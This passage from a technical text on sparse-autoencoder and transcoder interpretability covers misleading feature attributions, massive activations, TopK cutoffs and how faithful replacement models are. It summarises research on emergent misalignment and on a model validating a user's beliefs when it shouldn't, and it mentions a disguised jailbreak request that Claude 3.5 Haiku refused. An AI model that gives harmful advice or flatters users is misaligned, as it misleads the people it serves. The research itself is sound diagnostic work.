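An active feature may have little effect on a model's output, even if the feature's label is right. Its activation depends on the earlier layers and the dictionary's encoder, while its effect depends on its decoder vector and on what the later layers do with it. In the invented example of three features, the most active one had the smallest effect. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that a model wrote something because of Y just because a feature that means Y was active, though people often explain outputs this way. For example, someone who finds an emotion-related feature active while a model switches between two answers might conclude that something like distress caused the switching, when the feature may have had little effect on it. The conclusion is also unsafe if the label is wrong, as it was when Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "_6 + _9"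 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

### Active features with little effect

Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations accurately, whether or not later layers use the reconstructed information. An activation vector can contain information that doesn't affect the next token, such as facts that only matter several sentences later. The dictionary needs features for this information too, and a larger dictionary can include more of them.

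Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared SAEs of different sizes for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. From the smallest SAE (16,384 features) to the largest (1,048,576), the number of features with a firing frequency above 1 in 10,000 rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number whose attribution score passed a fixed threshold rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The ratio of the second number to the first therefore fell from 2.1 to 0.6 percent.

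The figure of 328 follows from the threshold, which Sarkar and Deka set so that the top 2 percent of the smallest dictionary would pass. The slow growth is a finding, but it probably overstates how many features do nothing. The score is an average over 200 prompts, so a feature that is active on one prompt in 100 needs a hundred times the effect of a constantly active feature to get the same score. This problem is more likely in larger dictionaries, where feature splitting produces narrower features that could miss the threshold and still be decisive on the few prompts where they are active. The attribution scores also had a correlation of only 0.36 with the effects of zeroing features, compared with 0.84 for activation patching. The study supports the claim that most of the features a large dictionary adds have small average effects on ordinary text, but it does not establish how many of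 them matter on a particular prompt.

### Choosing features by attribution

Researchers who want to explain unwanted behaviour often look for features that are more active in a model with the behaviour than in one without it. OpenAI's interpretability team used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. They compared feature activations before and after the fine-tuning, selected the features that changed most, and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so this selection can miss the ones that do.

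Dupre la Tour and Mossing's alternative needs only one model. They collect prompts to which the model sometimes gives a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and they estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer. They use the gradient score described earlier, with the log-probability of the whole answer as the target and an average over many prompts as the baseline. They replace the feature's activation with the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's decoder vector. A positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. For each pair of answers, they average the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtract the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned answer's. They then average these differences over all the pairs.

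Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every feature has identical activations on the prompt's tokens in both cases. The attribution scores on those tokens differ only because the gradients do, which makes this an unusually clear case of attribution revealing a difference that activations cannot.

The first experiment used 35 pairs of answers and a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and, for comparison, the 100 with the largest activation differences between this misaligned model and an aligned one. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model or amplified it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. More of the features chosen by attribution than of those chosen by activation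 changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second experiment, with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both experiments. It also had the strongest steering effects in the aligned models, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, while its decoder vector points towards tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". A researcher who had labelled it from the texts alone might have called it "political commentary" and seen no connection to bad health advice.

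The comparison between the two ways of choosing features isn't entirely fair, because one list compares two models and the other compares two answers from the same model. Some of the advantage may come from pairing answers to the same prompt rather than from attribution itself. The steering results show what a feature can do when amplified, which is weaker evidence about what it did in the original answers. The scores also describe whole answers averaged over many prompts. To explain why the model chose a particular word, a researcher would have to compute them for that word's logit difference.

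### Effects that change with the context

A feature that raises the logit of "France" on several tested prompts may not do so on others. The feature's decoder vector is fixed, but later layers combine it with everything else in the residual stream, so the same vector can have different effects on different prompts.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent these effects are. They used three kinds of SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in every logit. This gives one long vector $\Delta^{(c)}$ for each context $c$. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives $v^{(c)}$, and the average similarity between the $n$ contexts is

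$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}v^{(c)}\cdot v^{(c')}$$

If removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" and changes nothing else, $C$ is 1. If removing it lowers only the logit of "apple" in one context and only that of "car" in another, the two vectors of logit changes have a dot product of 0. When $C$ was low, Hoang and colleagues looked for other patterns, such as effects that all lie within a few dimensions.

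They expected features that represent facts to have the most consistent effects. To find such features, they used prompts about which country a city is in and selected the features needed to change the country in the model's answer. The table shows the results for features with at least eight usable contexts.

| SAE | Features tested | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional pattern | Other or no clear pattern |
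|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,632 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 729 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,214 |

Only 25 of 10,632 features had the same kind of effect across contexts. Even a feature with a clear meaning may have no single effect on the output. For example, removing a "France" feature might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and those of other languages in another.

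The other group of features came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as repeating a word that had followed an earlier sequence or applying a made-up rule. Across four tasks and three SAEs, Hoang and colleagues selected 239 features that were active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples. Three had one consistent direction, three had a low-dimensional pattern, 74 had scattered effects, and the tests could not classify the remaining 159.

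These features were still important in one task, where the prompt assigns labels to sets of words and the model has to give the right label. Zeroing nine TopK features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while zeroing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent on average. A feature that helps to copy a word has to make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" more likely on another, so it can be essential to the task without making any particular token more likely across prompts.

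Hoang and colleagues' results are compatible with the reliable effects that Liu and Deng measured when they zeroed single features, although the two seem to conflict. Liu and Deng measured the effect on one token in the best case, using only features with a coherent group of top tokens, each on the prompt that activated it most. Hoang and colleagues tested features chosen for their role in a task and found that the effects on the whole vocabulary varied across prompts.

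Some of the scatter may also be noise. Hoang and colleagues kept every effect larger than numerical zero and then ignored its size, so a feature that hardly affects the output could look as inconsistent as an important one. They also studied only one layer of one model and had to choose the thresholds for calling a pattern consistent. Even so, one in 400 is low enough that a researcher shouldn't assume a feature has the same effect on one prompt as on another. The inconsistency is a reason not to reuse a trace of one prediction for a different prompt, but it doesn't undermine the original trace, which is meant to describe only the effect on its own prompt.

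### Large effects for the wrong reason

Ablation measures a feature's effect directly, but a feature can score highly because removing it breaks the reconstruction, even if the model did not use the concept in the feature's label.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions. Early MLP layers produce these values, which depend little on the input and attract attention to those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that massive activations can make a model's activations vary almost entirely along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance.

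An SAE has to reconstruct this component. It could use one feature that points along the component, but several features that each point partly along it work just as well if their other parts cancel out. For example, suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the two-dimensional vector (100, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction and the second represents everything else. Two features with decoder vectors (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with an activation of 100, add up to (100, 0).

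Zeroing the first feature leaves (50, −87). This halves the dominant component and gives the vector a large second coordinate that the model never produced. Later layers would respond to that coordinate, and the output could change drastically. We would learn nothing from that change about what the first feature means, because the feature's second coordinate only cancelled the other feature's.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the cancellation explains the damage. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss on ordinary text. For the top 50 features, they removed only the part outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage, so most of the damage came from the broken cancellation rather than from losing the dominant component.

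Many combinations of features can reconstruct the same component, so SAEs with different random starting points learn different combinations. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if another SAE for the same activations had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. This is surprising because features that matter to the model should be easier to find again. The features that share the dominant component made up about 1 percent of each dictionary, but in the most affected models they filled the top of the importance ranking.

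Researchers can correct the ranking without retraining by excluding features whose decoder vectors point even slightly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan excluded those with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more, which removed at most 4 percent of the features in use. At least 77.5 percent of the new top 50 recurred in other SAEs. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance had come from the excluded features.

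A better remedy is to remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It also improved the reconstruction of everything else by up to 33.9 percent.

The choice of baseline matters too. Instead of setting a feature to zero, Delisle and Tan replaced its activation with another value it takes when active. In GPT-2, this alone raised the recurrence of the top features to 83 percent. In Pythia-1.4B, recurrence reached only 27.5 percent, so a different baseline helps with some models but isn't a general solution.

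The problem also varies by model and layer. The two Gemma 2 models showed little of it, and in Pythia-1.4B it disappeared at the last layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, the massive activations occur mostly at the first position, and excluding that position reduced the dominant component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7 percent after the same exclusion. Before trusting an ablation ranking, a researcher should therefore compute the dominant component's share for that model and layer and check whether the top features point along its direction.

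### The token where a feature is active

Interfaces for inspecting features usually highlight the tokens where a feature is active. Attention may have brought the information that activates the feature from another token, but readers easily mistake the highlighted word for the reason the feature is active. Earlier examples include the "rabbit" features that Lindsey and colleagues found on a newline and the Zambia features that Luger and colleagues found on the word "a".

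The most direct measurements of this mismatch come from image models. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced this activation mainly to a region showing spilled pills. The feature was active only when the image also contained a frowning face, so a person looking at the floor patch would have missed both causes.

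To check that tracing finds the real causes, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches back one at a time. Adding the patches with the highest attribution scores first restored a feature's activation more effectively than starting with the patches where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches were rare before layer 9, and the only ones there involved features on a special token that summarises the whole image. They peaked at layer 22, affecting about 14 percent of the features. This makes sense, because each attention layer mixes in more information from other positions.

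The 14 percent figure can't be carried over to language models. In an image transformer, every patch can receive information from every other patch, while in a language model a token's position can receive it only from itself and earlier positions. Han and colleagues also judged the mismatches by eye. But the mechanism is the same, and an attribution graph already includes a way to avoid the mistake, because its edges lead from the position where a feature is active back to the words that activated it. A list of active features with highlighted tokens doesn't have those edges.

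### Features that matter because they are off

The misleading features in the cases so far were all active, but an explanation can also go wrong because the important feature is inactive. An attribution graph contains only active features, so it can't show that the model gave an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. "Can't answer" features are active for Batkin, but features for a known name suppress them for Jordan. A full explanation of why the model wrote "basketball" therefore includes both what made "basketball" more likely than other sports and what stopped the model from declining.

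A made-up example shows why the graph leaves out the second part. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 4 from features for the form of the question and −5 from features for a known name.

| Name in the question | From the question | From the name | Total input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Known | 4 | −5 | −1 | 0 |

For the known name, the "can't answer" feature has zero activation, so it isn't in the graph. Neither is the edge of −5, because an edge needs a node at each end. The known-name features may then have little influence in the graph and disappear when the researcher prunes it, even though the model would have declined to answer without them. Ablating the known-name features on the Jordan prompt would reveal the mechanism, because the input to the "can't answer" feature would return to 4 and that feature would become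 active. Ablating the "can't answer" feature itself would have no effect, since it is already at zero.

A researcher looking only at the Jordan prompt would have little reason to examine the inactive "can't answer" feature. Almost every feature in the dictionary is inactive on any given prompt, and most are inactive because nothing activates them. A contrasting prompt narrows the search. If two prompts differ only in the name and the model answers one but declines the other, the features active on only one of them are candidates for the cause. Once this comparison identifies a "can't answer" feature, the researcher can calculate its inputs on the Jordan prompt in the usual way, including the negative ones, even though its activation there is zero.

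The right prompts to compare depend on the research question. Comparing Dallas with Oakland helped to identify the features for each state, but the model gives a capital in both cases, so this pair couldn't show what makes it answer rather than decline. Researchers have to suspect that the model might have declined before they think of using an invented name. Contrasting prompts therefore work well for testing a suspicion about a suppressed feature, but they may miss ones that researchers haven't thought of.

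### Present in the model but missing from the dictionary

A concept can also be present when the feature that seems to represent it is inactive, even when nothing specifically suppresses that feature. Bal (2026) demonstrated this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* with a small artificial network that compresses 32 concepts into eight dimensions. The network learned to represent 22 of them, and their true directions are known because the setting is artificial. Bal trained an SAE with 128 features on the network's activations and looked for the decoder vector closest to each concept's direction, counting it as a match if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.9.

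A well-trained SAE had a match for all 22 concepts. But two of the matching features were never active in 500 samples that contained only their concept, although both similarities were above 0.999. The network represented some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one feature for the whole line. Activations can't be negative, so the feature was active for one concept and stayed at zero for its opposite.

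Zeroing such a feature has no effect on the opposite concept, because there is no activation to remove. But when Bal added one of these features with a negative sign, the output for the opposite concept rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. A researcher who relied on steering would conclude that the feature controls the concept, while one who relied on activity or ablation would conclude that the two are unconnected. Both measurements would be correct, but only the ablation result describes what the feature did on an ordinary input.

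Bal states in the abstract that up to 77 percent of the features that passed the similarity test in a poorly trained SAE were inactive in this way. However, that figure is 17 of all 22 closest features, most of which had not passed. In a repeat with more controlled training, 18 features passed and three of them were inactive. Bal also ran the test on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven features passed, and one of them was never active. The mechanism is clear in the artificial network, but seven features are too few to estimate how common it is in language models.

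### Just below the cutoff

A TopK SAE computes a score for each feature at each token and keeps only the $K$ largest, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores. A feature that scores just below the cutoff is inactive, but a small change elsewhere can make it active.

In a hypothetical SAE with three features and $K=2$, an intervention in an earlier layer lowers feature B's score by 0.2 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

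| Feature | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Activation after | Change predicted by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

B becomes inactive and C becomes active in its place. An attribution graph that assumes the same features stay active predicts a change of −0.2 for B and no change for C, but the actual changes are −3.0 and +2.9. The length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change is 0.97, barely better than the score of 1 for predicting no change.

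Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often zeroing one feature changes which features are active in the next layer. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The set of active features changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total squared change in activations. A weaker intervention, multiplying the feature's activation by 0.9, changed the set in only 19 to 25 percent of cases.

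Li solves this by calculating the predicted change in every feature's score, including inactive ones, and then selecting the top $K$ again. In the example above, this would correctly remove B and add C. On the SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error after zeroing a feature from 0.739 to 0.121. The remaining error comes from the nonlinearity of the model's own layers. Anyone who needs only the new activations can get them exactly by rerunning the layer, which was also faster for the number of interventions at a typical position.

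Better predictions of the activations did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M on a subject–verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the actual change, over 4,893 interventions. The average error was 0.146 when the same features stayed active and 0.285 when Li selected them again. Selecting again was worse than predicting no change, which would have given an error of 0.237.

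The table suggests why. The activation vector has moved just enough to lower one score by 0.2, but the SAE now describes it with C instead of B. This is a large change in the description, so the reconstruction error has to change as well to make up the difference. In the public TopK SAEs, the part of the reconstruction due to features switching on or off changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activations did, at the median, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. Li's test on the output kept the old error, so the excess remained.

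A feature that becomes active after an intervention may reflect a change in how the SAE encodes the activations more than a change in what the model computes. In self-repair, components also respond to an ablation, but there the model's own computation compensates for the loss. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher can check whether the new feature still affects the output when the reconstruction error is free to change with it.

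The problem is much smaller when features don't compete. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change, because a ReLU feature starts from zero and grows gradually. JumpReLU features, which Ameisen and colleagues use in their cross-layer transcoders, jump when they reach their thresholds, but one feature switching on doesn't force another off. Li didn't measure JumpReLU features, so the size of the problem for them is unknown.

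The cutoff affects which features appear in a trace even without any intervention. Li trained several TopK SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one SAE's attribution graph from another's. Using all of the second SAE's features, the rebuilt graph captured 85 percent of the original, measured by squared edge weights. Using only its active features, it captured 47 percent. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of this drop, while adding back a random 10 percent recovered 11 percent. Features that just miss the cutoff in one SAE represent much of what active features represent in another, so a feature's absence from a TopK trace is weak evidence that the model didn't use what the feature represents.

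## How far the stand-in model matches the real one

An attribution graph traces the local replacement model, which matches the original model's output on one prompt because error terms make up for every difference between the two. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder has learned what the original MLP layers do. To test this, researchers have to check whether the transcoder gives the same output without the error terms, how much of the computation it leaves unexplained, and whether it takes the same steps. A transcoder that does well on the first two checks may still take different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can sort the same list in quite different ways.

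### Matching the next token

Ameisen and colleagues test the output by running the replacement model without error terms. Every MLP output then comes from features alone, attention heads compute their own attention weights, and mistakes in early layers carry over into later ones. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 percent of cases. Larger dictionaries matched more often, and cross-layer transcoders matched more often than separate transcoders for each layer.

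To exclude trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This made the test harder than one on ordinary text. The replacement model would presumably do better on easy tokens, such as the last word of a stock phrase, but few people need those predictions explained.

Other match rates are hard to compare with this one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 percent for a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The transcoders probably don't explain the whole difference. Prompts written for a single task can make the next token nearly certain, and any part of the original model that stays in place during the test makes a match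 more likely. A match rate therefore means little unless readers know how the prompts were chosen and what the transcoder replaced.

The 50 percent figure also applies only to the 18-layer model, while the best-known traces are of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7 percent, with 235 active features. We therefore shouldn't assume that Haiku's replacement model would match as often.

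*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to find out where a replacement model goes wrong. Researchers can replace one MLP layer at a time with a transcoder, replace all the layers but give each transcoder the original model's residual stream, or replace all the layers and let the errors spread, as Ameisen and colleagues did. If the transcoders reproduced each layer's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results. A large drop in performance when errors spread shows that they build up from layer to layer.

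The same paper proposes decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. At a given level of sparsity, this method did better than both kinds of transcoder in their usual form. Some of the advantage may come from training the new method to match the model's final output, since the transcoders were trained only to match the output of each MLP layer.

### Completeness and replacement scores

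The next-token test is strict, since one early mistake can change the answer even if the features represent most of the computation correctly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use two scores that measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the words to the output that pass only through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or words instead of errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. If $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors, then

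$$\text{replacement}=\frac{\sum_{\text{words}} I_n}{\sum_{\text{words}} I_n+\sum_{\text{errors}} I_n},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

In the small graph from the section on tracing, the two words had influences of 0.6 and 0.125 and the error had 0.275, so the replacement score is 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.725. The output gets none of its input from errors, F1 gets 20 percent and F2 gets 50 percent. Weighting their error-free shares by 1, 0.75 and 0.25 gives a completeness score of (1 + 0.6 + 0.125)/2, or about 0.86. Completeness is higher because it counts every explained step, even if the path later runs into an error.

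As an example, Ameisen and colleagues show two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each node's input, but with separate transcoders far fewer paths get back to a word without passing through an error. Path length could account for most of this difference. In the earlier comparison, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the other kind. If 80 percent of the influence survives each step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. At 78 percent, a path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. These results are close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but the agreement may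 be partly luck, because Ameisen and colleagues give the path lengths beside a different example prompt. Still, a method that draws shorter paths generally gets a higher replacement score, whether or not the original model takes fewer steps.

A high score doesn't make a graph readable either. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph using all the neurons in the MLP layers would have a replacement score of 1, since it leaves nothing out. Scores with the same name can also measure different things. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's versions count only features that someone has grouped. They measure how much of the graph a simplified diagram covers, so leaving a feature ungrouped lowers the score even if the transcoder represents it perfectly.

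Averages can also hide prompts where features explain almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the wording with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph can't show how Haiku recognised the request as harmful.

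This failure is expected, because the transcoder saw little text like this in training. It still seriously limits investigations of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since those attempts often rely on unusual text. Users can at least see this problem in the graph, where it appears as error nodes. But when a transcoder reproduces the activations through a different mechanism from the real model's, there may be no error node to reveal the mismatch.

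### Whether changes spread in the same way

If the replacement model takes the same steps as the original, changing a feature should have the same effects in both. Ameisen and colleagues first tested this for pairs of features. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the relative change in the features that came after it. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72.

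That is a good result, but the test is easier than it looks. It used constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two, which almost guarantees some direct effects, as explained earlier. It also compared absolute values, so a graph that had the sign of an effect wrong could score just as well.

To compare the models as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues next made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention fixed in both. Then they compared how the activations changed in every later layer. For the change, they used random directions, encoder vectors of features, or changes to earlier features. They consider the last of these closest to what happens on real text.

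One layer after the change, the stand-in model's response and the real model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and between 0.6 and 0.8 in a more detailed comparison. Even at 0.8, a prediction with the same length as the real response would have a squared error of $2-2\times0.8=0.4$ times the real response's squared length. This fits the measured normalised error of about 0.4.

Over further layers, the responses then diverged gradually in direction but became very different in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors are responsible. In the original model, a large addition to the residual stream increases the divisor, which weakens the addition's effect. The local replacement model keeps the divisor fixed, so this weakening doesn't occur.

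Larger dictionaries reconstructed ordinary activations better but did slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change, and worse still at predicting its size. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee more faithful steps. Separate transcoders for each layer predicted directions about as accurately as the cross-layer transcoder. Their errors were smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster.

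Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with their successful interventions on individual prompts. The two are compatible if the interventions were an easier test. Replacing Texas features with California features only had to make "Sacramento" the most likely token, so the prediction would have counted as correct even if the graph had been badly wrong about the size of the effect. An edge between nearby layers therefore deserves more trust than a numerical prediction about what happens ten layers later.

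### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can reproduce every activation and still get the steps wrong. The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

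$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore first compares the inputs within each pair and then combines the two results.

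The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating a single feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table, four of which each recognised one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. A simplified version of such a feature is

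$$z=\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

This feature is 1 if $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 for every other input. Since a cross-layer feature can write to several layers, this one can supply the correct values of $e$ and $g$ and also write the final answer $i$. The trace then runs straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network computes the answer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

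We can see the mistake by setting $e$ to zero in the real network on the input that activates $z$. The sum $e+f+g+h$ drops from 2 to 1, so $i$ drops from 1 to 0. But $z$ depends only on the inputs, which haven't changed, so the transcoder still predicts that $i$ is 1. The transcoder has no reconstruction errors on the 16 inputs, so neither comparing outputs on them nor letting errors spread would reveal the mistake.

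The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut of using one feature that writes to many layers instead of many features that each write to one. The penalty on each feature depends on the length of its decoder vectors joined together, which is only $\sqrt N$ if the feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. The tanh in the penalty flattens this growth further, so once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. For example, if the constant times the activation is 1, the penalty for one feature that writes to nine layers is tanh(3), or about 1.0, while the penalty for nine features that each write to one layer is 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9.

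A lookup table needs more features than a step-by-step computation because it needs one for each combination of inputs. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at a token, not on how many are in the dictionary. A dictionary can easily hold sixteen combinations, but ordinary language has far too many to store this way, so shortcuts in real transcoders are presumably more common for frequent, repetitive text than for new combinations of ideas.

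The researchers found signs of the same tendency in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers. In graphs with separate transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

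This evidence suggests that real transcoders skip steps, but doesn't prove it. Cross-layer transcoders are supposed to shift activity to early layers whenever later layers only reinforce the same information. In a preliminary result from two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less similar it tends to be to any of the model's own neurons. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers and models.

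### When a shorter path is a better one

In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of seven features with features in layer 1. If the model only strengthens the same signal from layer to layer, merging the features loses nothing and makes the path less likely to break. In a chain of seven, one feature missing from the dictionary would leave an error node in the middle, and the reader couldn't trace the path past it.

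But the cross-layer graph also left out the interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features. If the original model has that interaction, Ameisen and colleagues count the omission as unfaithfulness.

The researchers who built the XOR network suggest a test that could show which description is right: removing what the earlier layer writes from the later layer's input. Most of the signal should survive if the later layer was only adding to a signal that was already there, but the result should disappear if the later layer was computing something new from what the earlier one wrote. Ablating a neuron without isolating this connection isn't enough, because the neuron may also affect the output directly.

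### Two explanations of the MIT licence

Different transcoders can also lead to different accounts of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a short text included with much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100 percent. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had only memorised the text or general knowledge of language also contributed.

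With separate transcoders, two groups of late features promoted the answer. One promoted any word related to selling, such as "sold" or "sale". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. On this account, the model uses ordinary grammar and adds some memorised information about the licence.

The cross-layer graph also had a feature for words related to selling, but this feature connected mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word of a memorised text.

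The researchers then tested whether the verb features have a more general role. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set the features to −0.7 times their original activation, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model can't have memorised.

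These results are good evidence that the direction matters in the model's computation and that a complete explanation should include it, but they don't show that the grammar account as a whole is right. Later layers can respond to a strong change in a direction even if that direction contributed little to the original prediction. A single prompt, with no known mechanism to compare against, also can't rule out that the model mostly looks up the text and that the separate transcoders add steps it doesn't take.

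### Memorising what the model computes

Olah describes another way in which a transcoder can go wrong, and this one also affects transcoders that cover a single layer. He started with a layer that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, which takes two neurons per number:

$$y_k=\text{ReLU}(x_k)+\text{ReLU}(-x_k)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p$, much more common than the others. This input has a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. When $p$ made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. The transcoder had memorised $p$, whereas the original layer treats it like any other input.

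Sparsity also explains this, because a faithful transcoder needs three active features to reproduce $p$, while the memorised version needs only one. Olah found that the effect depends on how often the input repeats, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

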